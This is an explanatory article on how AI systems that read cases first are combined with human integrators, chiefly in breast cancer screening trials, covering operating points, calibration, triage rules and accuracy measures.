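# AI that analyses first and humans who integrate the results: how the division of labour works

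## What it means for AI to analyse first and a human to integrate

In some workplaces, an AI system examines a case or produces a forecast on its own. A human expert then combines its result with other evidence and decides. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, have studied this arrangement more than most professions, and the largest trials have been in breast screening. Versions of it also exist in forecasting, fact-checking and general diagnosis.

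The AI gives an independent read, meaning a judgement on the case reached without seeing anyone else's, and a person weighs this read before anyone acts on it. Some humans may start work on the case before the AI does. The person weighing the read usually has something the AI lacks, such as an earlier scan or a conversation with the patient.

### An imaging case and a forecasting case

The breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two readers judge each mammogram and say whether to recall the woman for further tests. This double reading is standard in most European screening programmes. The English guidance *Breast screening*, which the government last updated in September 2024, makes it mandatory. Blind reading, where the second reader does not see the first reader's opinion,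 is optional. Even when a service wants blind reading, the second reader may see the first opinion on the paperwork.

When the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where an experienced human reader or a small panel reviews it and makes the final decision. Some services also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall, usually to lower a high recall rate. In its guideline work on double reading, the European Commission uses "arbitration" only for a third reader and "consensus" for a discussion between the original two, while the NHS also calls a panel's decision arbitration. Reviewers mostly see cases that a reader has already flagged, so they can cancel needless recalls but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

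Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI system. They took the past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and paired the first reader's original decision with that of a system built by Google, where several of the authors work. The AI analysed the mammograms alone. When a centre's rules called for arbitration, two human readers integrated the results by reviewing the case together, with the AI's assessment and any earlier mammograms available, and agreeing on whether to recall the woman. In this test, the combination was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points.

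Forecasting offers a much older case. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men released on parole in Illinois, which Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe to be the earliest comparison of its kind. For each man, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as his age, his crime and his previous offences, favoured success on parole, and used the count as a forecast. Some parole boards later used tables of this sort. No AI in the modern sense is involved, but a board member who receives the forecast, reads the file, interviews the prisoner and then decides is doing the same job as the arbitrating pair in London.

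### Live assistance and full automation

One of the two arrangements closest to this one is the live assistant, which shows its findings to an expert who is still making up their mind. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists this "concurrent" use beside two others: AI as an independent reader, and AI for triage, where its result is used to decide how much human attention a case gets. The same software can serve in all three roles. But once a radiologist has seen the AI's marks, there is no separate human opinion to compare with them, so when the two agree, nobody can tell how much the AI influenced the radiologist.

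Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, sort human-AI teams into assistance, combination and delegation. Their example of combination is a project that identified exploding stars by using a fixed rule to merge volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network. Their example of delegation is online content moderation, where a model catches the obviously prohibited posts and passes the ambiguous ones to people. AI-first work with human integration shares features with both. It keeps two separate opinions, as combination does, but a person rather than a fixed rule merges them. As in delegation, a rule often determines which cases that person sees.

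In full automation, by contrast, the AI's output is the final answer. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, distinguishes this "autonomous" AI from "augmentative" AI, which works with a radiologist. The argument for autonomy is that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make results worse, as Medical Economics reported in August 2026. The American College of Physicians holds instead that AI should complement physicians' decision-making, not replace it.

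Much of this dispute depends on what the human knows. An expert who sees only what the AI sees can add nothing to a sufficiently good AI, but Nalisnick and colleagues point out that an expert with further evidence can outperform even the best possible predictor built on the AI's inputs on some cases. That is a reason to keep a human integrator only where the extra evidence is real and the human can weigh it properly, and weighing it properly is the harder condition to meet.

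### How to measure accuracy

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have breast cancer. A reader, human or AI, judges every mammogram with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 97%. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls for further tests, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
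|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 298 | 358 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,622 | 9,642 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The reader finds 60 cancers and misses 20. Of the 9,920 healthy women, 3%, or about 298, come back for tests they did not need. The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer, is 60 out of 358, or about 17%. The negative predictive value, the share of women sent home who do not have cancer, is 9,622 out of 9,642, or 99.8%.

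Five out of six recalls are false alarms, even though specificity is 97%, because the disease is so rare that 3% of the women without it outnumber 75% of the women with it. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, since a program that cleared every woman would be right 99.2% of the time but would find no cancer.

Sensitivity and specificity are roughly properties of the reader, but the predictive values also depend on how common the disease is in the population. If 800 of the 10,000 women had cancer, the same reader would find 600 of them and wrongly recall 276 others, so the positive predictive value would rise from 17% to 68% and the negative predictive value would fall to about 98%. Nina Kottler, a radiologist at the company Radiology Partners, says in an interview with Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, that where disease is rare, an AI's negative result deserves more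 trust than its positive one, and doctors need to check the positives.

Real screening figures are close to the example in some respects and far from it in others. In the study by Warren and colleagues, two human readers followed by arbitration had a specificity of 96.5% and a positive predictive value of 18%. But their sensitivity was only 48%, because the researchers tracked the women for 39 months and counted as missed both the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due, and the cancers found at the next screening round. When only the cancers detected by screening at the time are counted, the same readers had a sensitivity of 92.6%.

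All four measures are calculated from yes-or-no answers, but most AI systems produce a score, so someone has to choose the operating point, the score above which the output counts as a positive finding. A lower operating point catches more cancers but also causes more false recalls.

When the system gives a probability, it also matters whether that probability is calibrated: of the cases given 70%, about 70% should turn out positive. Nalisnick and colleagues define this formally. Let a rule Φ sort all cases into groups. A predictor *f* is calibrated with respect to Φ if, for every case *x* and every outcome *y*,

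*f*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) = P(*y* | Φ(*x*)),

so that the probability it gives to an outcome equals how often that outcome occurs in the group to which the case belongs. The choice of groups matters a great deal. Put all 10,000 women in one group, and a program that gives each of them a 0.8% chance of cancer is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone. Make the groups as fine as the data allow, and the calibrated predictor is the best that those data permit. An expert who has to combine an AI's "70%" with other evidence therefore needs to know that the figure is right on average, and also for what kind of case it is right.

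### Where the idea comes from

The question of how to combine a machine's result with an expert's judgement is older than AI in medicine. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave it its classic form in 1954, when he compared two ways of making predictions about a person: clinical judgement, in which an expert thinks the evidence over, and statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it. About 20 comparisons existed at the time. According to Grove and Meehl, who corrected one that Meehl had first scored for the clinicians, the formula did as well as the expert or better in all of them. In their later count of 136 studies, the formula was clearly ahead in 64, about equal to the experts in another 64, and behind in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate, according to *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues.

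In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more. This weakens the case for expecting a human integrator to improve results simply by knowing more. However, the studies do not settle the case against integration, because they compared experts with formulas and mostly do not show what an expert can do when given the formula's answer.

Grove and Meehl were impatient with the reply that good practitioners use both equations and human judgement. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts he will do poorly, the school can't both admit and reject him. Somebody has to decide which forecast prevails, or how far to adjust one towards the other. Any scheme in which AI analyses and a human integrates requires the same decision, even if its designers don't notice.

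Mammography then used a different order of work, with the human first. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection software for screening, the ImageChecker M1000. Retson and Eghtedari (2023), in *Expanding Horizons*, explain that a laser scanner digitised the X-ray films and the program marked clusters of at least three bright spots, which might be calcium deposits, and dense masses with lines radiating from them. Insurance reimbursement followed in 2002, and 83% of practices used such software by 2012. The FDA required radiologists to interpret the images before they saw any marks, as *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* notes, so the program served as a check on a judgement they had already made.

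Early results were encouraging. In one study, using the software increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, but the recall rate also rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Larger studies of everyday practice did not confirm the benefit. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reviews work by Fenton and colleagues, who found that radiologists at community clinics read less accurately with the software than without it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* suggests that the likely reason is the number of false marks, between one and two per case. At that rate, the software would make 10,000 to 20,000 false marks on the scans of the 10,000 women above, a group with 80 cancers.

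### Trusting too much and too little

Radiologists use two terms, drawn from experience with assistive software, for what can go wrong. Automation bias is giving the AI's output too much weight relative to one's own evidence, and automation neglect is giving it too little. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement by European and North American societies, describes two forms of automation bias: a reader may fail to notice that the AI has missed something, or may accept a wrong finding despite evidence against it.

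Both terms assume there is a correct weight to give the machine's results, and that weight can't be inferred from how often people follow the machine. Radiologists in the study with the encouraging results rejected 97.4% of the software's marks, which is what careful readers should do when nearly all marks are false. Showing neglect requires evidence that readers discarded results that would have made them more accurate.

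Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, believe that doctors using modern AI systems can err both by trusting them too much and by disregarding them. In July 2025 they published an editorial in the journal *Radiology* arguing for what they call role separation. They think doctors and AI should take charge of different parts of the work instead of looking at the same images together. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes their argument that merging the two efforts can lead to both errors, known as automation bias and automation neglect. Part of the evidence comes from a study by Rajpurkar's own group, summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, in which 227 radiologists did no better on average with AI help than without it.

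The editorial proposes three models, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes (RSNA is the Radiological Society of North America, the journal's publisher):

- **AI first.** The AI handles the opening stage of the work, for instance by gathering the relevant history from a patient's health records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist makes the findings, and the AI drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
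- **Case allocation.** A sorting rule sends some cases to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both.

Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation, according to Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. This approach includes letting AI rule out normal scans, assigning readers according to risk, and routing cases by complexity. They expect hospitals to combine different ways of dividing the work. A trauma centre might have AI analyse chest X-rays before doctors do overnight, but have doctors go first when it is teaching trainees.

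An AI second reader in breast screening doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. The human and the AI still do the same task on the same image, the duplication that role separation is supposed to end. Their readings are separate because neither has access to the other's opinion. This protects human readers from trusting the AI too much or too little, but only until arbitration, when they see its result.

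The argument also has a gap, because evidence that assistance disappoints does not yet show that separation works better. The editorial acknowledges this and calls for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the question as co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, which develops systems that look for many conditions in one scan. He told Orenstein that the evidence of bias comes from narrower tools, and that broader ones "might completely change this equation", possibly in favour of working side by side.

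For now, Rajpurkar and Topol reject both full automation and close assistance. They wrote that AI must become much better at managing clinical context before AI-first work can spread widely. For Rajpurkar, the turning point will be a system that can competently manage the range of tasks a senior medical resident (a doctor in specialist training) handles. "We're not there yet," he said in 2025. There has since been some progress on one of those tasks, drafting reports. On 30 November 2026 Aidoc announced results for First Read, an investigational system that drafts whole radiology reports directly from the images. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the evaluation covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, and the reviewing radiologists did not know which reports had used the system. This evidence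 comes from the vendor and covers only two kinds of imaging, and a resident also prepares cases and learns how a particular department works.

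## How the AI reaches its own result

The Google system that replaced the second reader in the London test works in stages, and each stage affects what the human reviewers later see. The test was part of AIMS (AI in Mammography Screening), a British research programme.

### From four images to one decision

A standard screening mammogram consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. As Warren and colleagues describe the system, a whole-case model processes all four images together and produces a prediction for the woman. A second model, the detector, draws boxes around possible lesions in each image. A hybrid model takes those boxes, along with the features in the whole-case model's last layer (a set of numbers that summarises the examination), and gives each box a score. The highest box score becomes the score for the case. If the boxes have scores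 *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub> and the operating point is *t*, the system recommends recall when

max(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>n</sub>) > *t*.

Suppose three boxes score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 (invented numbers). The case takes only the highest score, 0.8, so several mildly suspicious areas do not add up to a recall. With an operating point of 0.6, the system recommends recall and displays one box. With 0.3 it displays two, and with 0.9 it displays none and clears the woman. Reviewers see the boxes but not the scores, so a box that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily.

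Google trained the system on data from 76,142 women, most of them in the UK. Hologic machines produced 88.7% of the training examinations and Siemens machines 0.9%, although Siemens makes about 16% of the machines in the NHS programme.

The AI's read also usually comes first in time. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, connected the system to 12 London screening sites, where its results had no effect on anyone's care. The median time from the examination to the AI's result was 17.7 minutes, while the first human reader took about two days.

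### Choosing the operating point

Kelly and colleagues found that the case score behaved acceptably across different groups of women but was not calibrated well enough to be used as a probability of cancer. The operating point must therefore be set using past cases.

For AIMS, Google used 10,000 cases from each centre, all from women outside the main study, to choose the operating point with the highest sensitivity that each centre's clinical and workload limits allowed. This step does not change the models.

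The London sites showed how quickly such a choice can go out of date. The first operating points came from mammograms taken around 2016, and the live test began in late 2023. After about two weeks, the system was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers wanted the AI's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, so they raised the operating points, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Human readers recalled 4.7% at both services in that period, so the second service was still well outside the target. The team had to rely on recall rates because it takes years to learn which women had cancer, but a recall rate on target does not show that the system is recalling the right women.

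*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of changing the threshold on a Lunit system that scores lesions from 0 to 100. Lowering the threshold from the recommended 10 to 4.5 raised sensitivity from 88.7% to 92.1% but reduced specificity from 87.4% to about 79%, the level of the average human reader in that test.

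People have to review the extra false alarms. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, an evaluation in the Aberdeen area of a system called Mia, which has several preset operating points. Senior readers reviewed every woman whom Mia flagged but the usual two readers had not recalled. The researchers then calculated what a stricter operating point would have done.

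| Mia's setting | Extra reviews | Extra recalls | Extra cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive (used live) | 1,345 | 55 | 11 |
| Stricter (simulated) | 896 | 45 | 10 |

The more sensitive setting therefore led to 449 more reviews, ten more recalls and one more detected cancer. Most of the reviews took less than 30 seconds, so a service with enough senior readers might well accept the extra work.

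Some researchers use a formula to choose the threshold. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran an iCAD system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms and picked the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best single threshold was 23, while the best thresholds for the three types of machine were 16, 30 and 37. Using a separate threshold for each type cut the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers flagged from 109 to 111 out of 130.

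The gain is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, since the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, and one machine type had only 21 cancers. The Youden index also gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same value as a percentage point of specificity, although in this group a point of sensitivity is about one woman with cancer and a point of specificity is about 225 women without it. With a limit on recalls or reviews, like the one in AIMS, a service at least has to state which trade-off it accepts.

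### What the system leaves out

The Google system uses only the four current images. It does not compare them with earlier mammograms, as a human reader would, and it has no information about the woman's symptoms or past operations. Mia does not use earlier images either. When the senior readers in GEMINI dismissed one of Mia's flags, the reason in 53.6% of cases was that the area had not changed notably since earlier images. Less often, the flagged area was a surgical scar or a spot that doctors had already investigated and found harmless.

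Kelly and colleagues found that at first screenings, when neither the AI nor the human reader has earlier images, the Google system recalled 7.1% of women and the first human reader 11.8%, while the AI found at least as many cancers. At later screenings, the AI had the higher recall rate. This pattern is consistent with the AI's lack of access to earlier images.

Some examinations never reach the models. The Google system rejects mammograms of women with implants, images that need retaking for technical reasons, and any set that does not contain exactly four images. It needs one image of each of four views, so it cannot process a set with a view missing, and if there are two images of the same view, a person has to choose between them. These rules excluded 4,354 of the 50,000 women (8.7%) in the study by Warren and colleagues. In GEMINI, Mia did not read 10.4% of examinations. Incompatible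 equipment can also exclude many examinations at once. Blum and colleagues had to leave out 4,256 examinations from one site because its machine did not work with the AI for most of the study.

Two human readers still have to judge the excluded cases. A service that replaces its second reader with AI must therefore keep enough second readers for roughly one woman in ten, and a way to send them those cases. The accuracy figures for these systems do not apply to the excluded women, although in AIMS these women resembled the others in age, ethnicity and deprivation.

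### Accuracy without human help

Standalone performance is the AI's accuracy when its output is taken as the final answer. Three of the studies above compared it with human reading.

| System and cases | Cancers counted | AI sensitivity / specificity | Human sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 115,973 women at five UK services | Found within 39 months | 54.1% / 94.3% | 43.7% / 95.2% (first reader) |
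| iCAD, 22,673 Swiss mammograms, separate thresholds | Found at screening or within a year | 85.4% / 87.7% | 88.5% / 97.4% (two readers and a consensus meeting) |
| Lunit, 600 difficult UK test cases | Confirmed cancers in the test set | 88.7% / 87.4% | 87.5% / 79.2% (average reader) |

The 39-month follow-up lowers the Google system's sensitivity, as it does for the human readers in the London test. The system's sensitivity was 91.3% when Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers detected at the time. The human columns also differ, because the Swiss AI was compared with two radiologists and a meeting, which is a much harder standard to match than a single reader.

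The Google result is the most favourable to AI in ordinary screening. The system flagged about 200 more women with cancer than the first reader did, and about 1,000 more without it. That is roughly one cancer for every six additional recalls, about the usual yield of recalls, so the system did more than recall more people.

The European Society of Breast Imaging's practice recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*) cite a German study of more than a million mammograms in which standalone AI was less accurate than unaided radiologists. However, the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women and ordinary double reading found 4.50, but the AI recalled about half as many women.

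Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies with 1.2 million examinations. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the AI scores a randomly chosen case with cancer higher than one without. The average AUC was 0.89, but a new study's result would probably fall between 0.73 and 0.96. For this task 0.96 is excellent and 0.73 is poor, so a screening service can learn little from the average about the accuracy it will get. Newer studies did not report better accuracy than older ones.

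A study's choice of which cancers to count can also bias the comparison. Cancers found at screening are by definition ones that human readers caught, and interval cancers are ones that the human process missed. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* shows the effect in 249,402 Danish screenings. With its threshold set to match the first readers' sensitivity, the AI flagged fewer of the cancers found at screening (1,166 against 1,252) but more of the interval cancers (126 against 39).

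### Right about the woman, wrong about the spot

Much of the case for AI as an extra reader depends on cancers found only between screenings or at the next one. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, women with these cancers made up about a quarter of the system's correct recalls. But a flag is of little use to a reviewer if the box marks the wrong place.

Warren and colleagues checked whether the AI had marked the cancer itself in cases from the two London centres. Specialists marked where each cancer was, or where it later appeared, and the researchers compared these marks with the AI's boxes. The system flagged 27% of the interval cancers when judged by case, but found 16% when judged by lesion, which requires a box on the cancer itself. For cancers found at the next screening, the figures were 29% and 15%. In AIMS, the overlap between the AI's box and the specialist's needed to cover only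 about a tenth of their combined area to count as a hit, and a radiologist checked the doubtful cases.

The highest-score rule helps to explain the gap. Any box above the operating point triggers a recall, so when researchers score by case, a box on a harmless spot counts as a success if the woman also has a cancer. Some of these successes must be luck. The system marked at least one box in 7% of the women without cancer and would presumably do so about as often in women whose cancers did not yet show, which would account for roughly half of the 11-point gap. The hybrid model may also contribute, since it uses features of the whole examination and could score a box highly because of something elsewhere in the images. Nobody has tested that explanation.

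A Norwegian study of another system, Transpara, found the same problem in images from tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 interval cancers. Transpara marked the right spot in 16, marked only a wrong spot in 11, and gave the other 19 a low score and no mark. Three radiologists who reviewed the images knowing the diagnosis saw signs that might have justified a recall in only ten of the 16.

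The gap nearly disappears with easier cancers. In the test set that Taib and colleagues used, the Lunit system's sensitivity fell only from 88.7% by breast to 87.5% by lesion, while the average human reader's fell from 87.5% to 83.2%. Location errors are therefore most common in the early, faint cancers where an extra reader could help most.

### A language model's list of diagnoses

A language model that diagnoses patients usually works from a written case that includes symptoms, history and test results, so it can use much of the information that the mammography systems lack. It produces a list of possible diagnoses, with the most likely first and sometimes a probability beside each. The model generates the ranking and the probabilities piece by piece, like the rest of its text. It has no fixed detector and doesn't mark a box that someone could check.

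*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on joint and autoimmune diseases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 99.4% of specialist exam questions correctly. It chose the correct diagnosis from up to 18 candidates in 40 of 52 written cases (76.9%). Listing possible diagnoses without candidates to choose from is probably harder. In earlier work with the same collection of cases, the best of ten systems put the correct diagnosis first 57.1% of the time.

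Researchers test stated confidence by comparing it with results. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions. They then showed each model its own answer and asked for a rating from 0 to 100. The next step is to sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

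ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (|*B*<sub>*m*</sub>| / *n*) × |acc(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>) − conf(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>)|.

Here *n* is the number of answers, |*B*<sub>*m*</sub>| the number in bin *m*, acc the share of those that are correct, and conf their average stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It gives 40 more with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. The formula doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers also plot accuracy against confidence in a reliability diagram, where points below the diagonal show overconfidence.

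A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. In the study by Boie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model at 90.4%, but its calibration error was 0.094, compared with 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got 88.6% right. Calibration error varied even more by subject, averaging 0.041 for questions about skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

When a model lists several diagnoses, researchers have to decide which probability to test. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images as well as text, asks for four diagnoses whose probabilities add up to 1, and compares the highest probability with a graded score for the diagnosis. Some models listed a plausible diagnosis but assigned too much probability to poor alternatives.

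Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Madrid-García and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed answers without writing any text. Its average confidence matched its accuracy on exam questions, but on the written cases its confidence averaged 66% and its accuracy was 50%. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, which a clinic might be tempted to accept without review, 98.5% were correct on the exam, but only 11 of 13 were correct on the written cases.

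*Aletheia* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources, reports a calibration error of 0.275, with the weakest calibration for the most dangerous conditions. The screen is designed to show doctors mainly the order of the diagnoses, each with a bar for its relative standing and a label for how serious the condition is, rather than probabilities.

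## Deciding which cases a human sees

An AI score changes people's workload only if a rule uses it to decide who reads each case. The most cautious rule sends every case to human readers whatever the score. A service that wants to save time can clear the lowest-scoring cases without a human, vary the number of readers by score, or let the AI decide the cases where it is certain and send the rest to humans.

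For the 10,000 women in the earlier example, double reading takes 20,000 human readings. Triage by score would reduce that as follows.

| Rule | Human readings | Examinations no human reads |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for everyone | 20,000 | 0 |
| One reader for the 6,000 lowest scores, two for the rest | 14,000 | 0 |
| One reader for the 9,000 lowest scores, two for the rest | 11,000 | 0 |
| No reader for the 6,000 lowest scores, two for the rest | 8,000 | 6,000 |

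### Why a high negative predictive value proves little

Suppose the AI clears 6,000 of the 10,000 examinations, and 2 of the 80 cancers are among them. The negative predictive value is 5,998 out of 6,000, or 99.97%. A service that cleared 6,000 examinations at random would send home about 48 women with cancer and still have a negative predictive value of 99.2%. Any triage system that does better than chance would therefore fall between 99.2% and 100%, so a high negative predictive value alone is little evidence that the system works well.

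Comparing the share of examinations cleared with the share of cancers lost is more useful. Here the AI clears 60% of the examinations and loses 2.5% of the cancers, while clearing the same share at random would lose 60% of them. Human readers can then find at most 78 of the 80 cancers. The loss matters less if they would have missed the other two anyway. The reader in the example already misses 20 cancers, and a cancer faint enough to get a low score from the AI may well be one of them.

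Two cancers are also too few for a firm estimate. By the usual 95% interval, the long-run average for such a group could be from about 0.2 to 7, and at 7 the AI would be missing 9% of all cancers. A service therefore needs results from far more than 10,000 women and some way of auditing the cleared cases.

The remaining 4,000 examinations contain 78 cancers, so the prevalence rises from 8 to 19.5 per 1,000. A reader with the same sensitivity and specificity as before would recall about 58 women with cancer and 118 without, and the positive predictive value would rise from 17% to 33%. This estimate is optimistic because the AI has removed many of the easiest normal cases, and readers may also behave differently when cancer is more common.

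The threshold determines how much time triage saves and how many cancers it misses. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes two early studies that applied triage rules to past mammograms. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues found that a cautious threshold would have cut the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer. Balta and colleagues had a human read every case, but used one reader instead of two for AI scores of 1 to 7 out of 10. This would have cut the workload by 32.6% without missing any cancer that screening had found.

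### One reader or two

In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the largest trial of triage, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI scored each examination in its group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to Hospital Healthcare. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

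About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. With two readers for the other 10%, that makes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% recorded in the trial.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts of cancers found and women recalled come from Healio's *Q&A* (2025).

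| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the rates with and without AI support was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which just met that standard. The result does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily explain a gap of 11 cases. Lund University's announcement nonetheless highlighted the 12% fall. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though the researchers report these figures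 only descriptively.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, but MASAI counted only interval cancers as missed, so the 80.5% is 338 / (338 + 82). Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If most of the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more than 11. Most of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish these possibilities.

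MASAI also removed the second reader from most examinations while giving the remaining readers the AI's marks. Removing a reader is unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the gain in detection probably came from the marks, or from the extra attention that readers paid to high scores. The trial therefore supports making both changes together, but it does not show what would happen if a service adopted the triage rule and hid the marks.

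In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, listed other limits of the trial. It took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. Experience seems especially important when nine in ten examinations have only one human reader.

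### No reader at all

A Spanish trial called AITIC tested a rule under which no human reads the low-risk examinations. Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba led the trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). It included 31,301 women who had routine screening by digital mammography or tomosynthesis between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers applied two strategies to every examination. In one, two radiologists read it separately without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara cleared low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read the rest with its support.

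Because of this paired design, radiologists still read the examinations that the AI had cleared, as part of the standard strategy. The researchers could therefore see which cancers the AI strategy would have missed, and no woman depended on the AI alone.

The AI strategy reduced the reading workload by 63.6% and raised the detection rate by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it also led to 14.8% more recalls, so it failed the trial's non-inferiority test on that measure. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For every 1,000 women, the AI strategy therefore led to about seven more recalls and found about one more cancer. The standard strategy also found about one cancer for every seven or eight recalls, so the extra recalls were about as productive as the usual ones.

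Clearing an examination cannot cause a recall, so the increase in recalls must have come from the third of examinations that radiologists read with AI support. It occurred only with digital mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, neither changed much, although the workload fell by 65.5%. The tomosynthesis figures better show the effect of triage alone, because AI support seems to have made little difference to the final decisions in that group.

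*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers. In ten of those cases, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer. Radiologists may have dismissed some of the 11 when reading examinations with AI support, so clearing low-risk examinations could have missed at most 11 of the cancers that standard reading found. The count excludes any cancers that both strategies missed.

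A clinic could not simply copy this rule. ScreenPoint Medical notes that its American clearance and European certificate cover Transpara only as an aid for a physician interpreting the images, and that nobody should base a decision about a patient on Transpara's analysis alone.

Even a large cut in readings may save less work than it appears to. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) collected figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway for *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Reading mammograms for the 2024 screening programme required 6.5 working years, only 9% of the breast radiologists' total work, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 4.5%. The researchers assumed that each reading took one minute and that assessing each recalled woman took an hour. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 working years,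 more than the 3.3 saved on reading.

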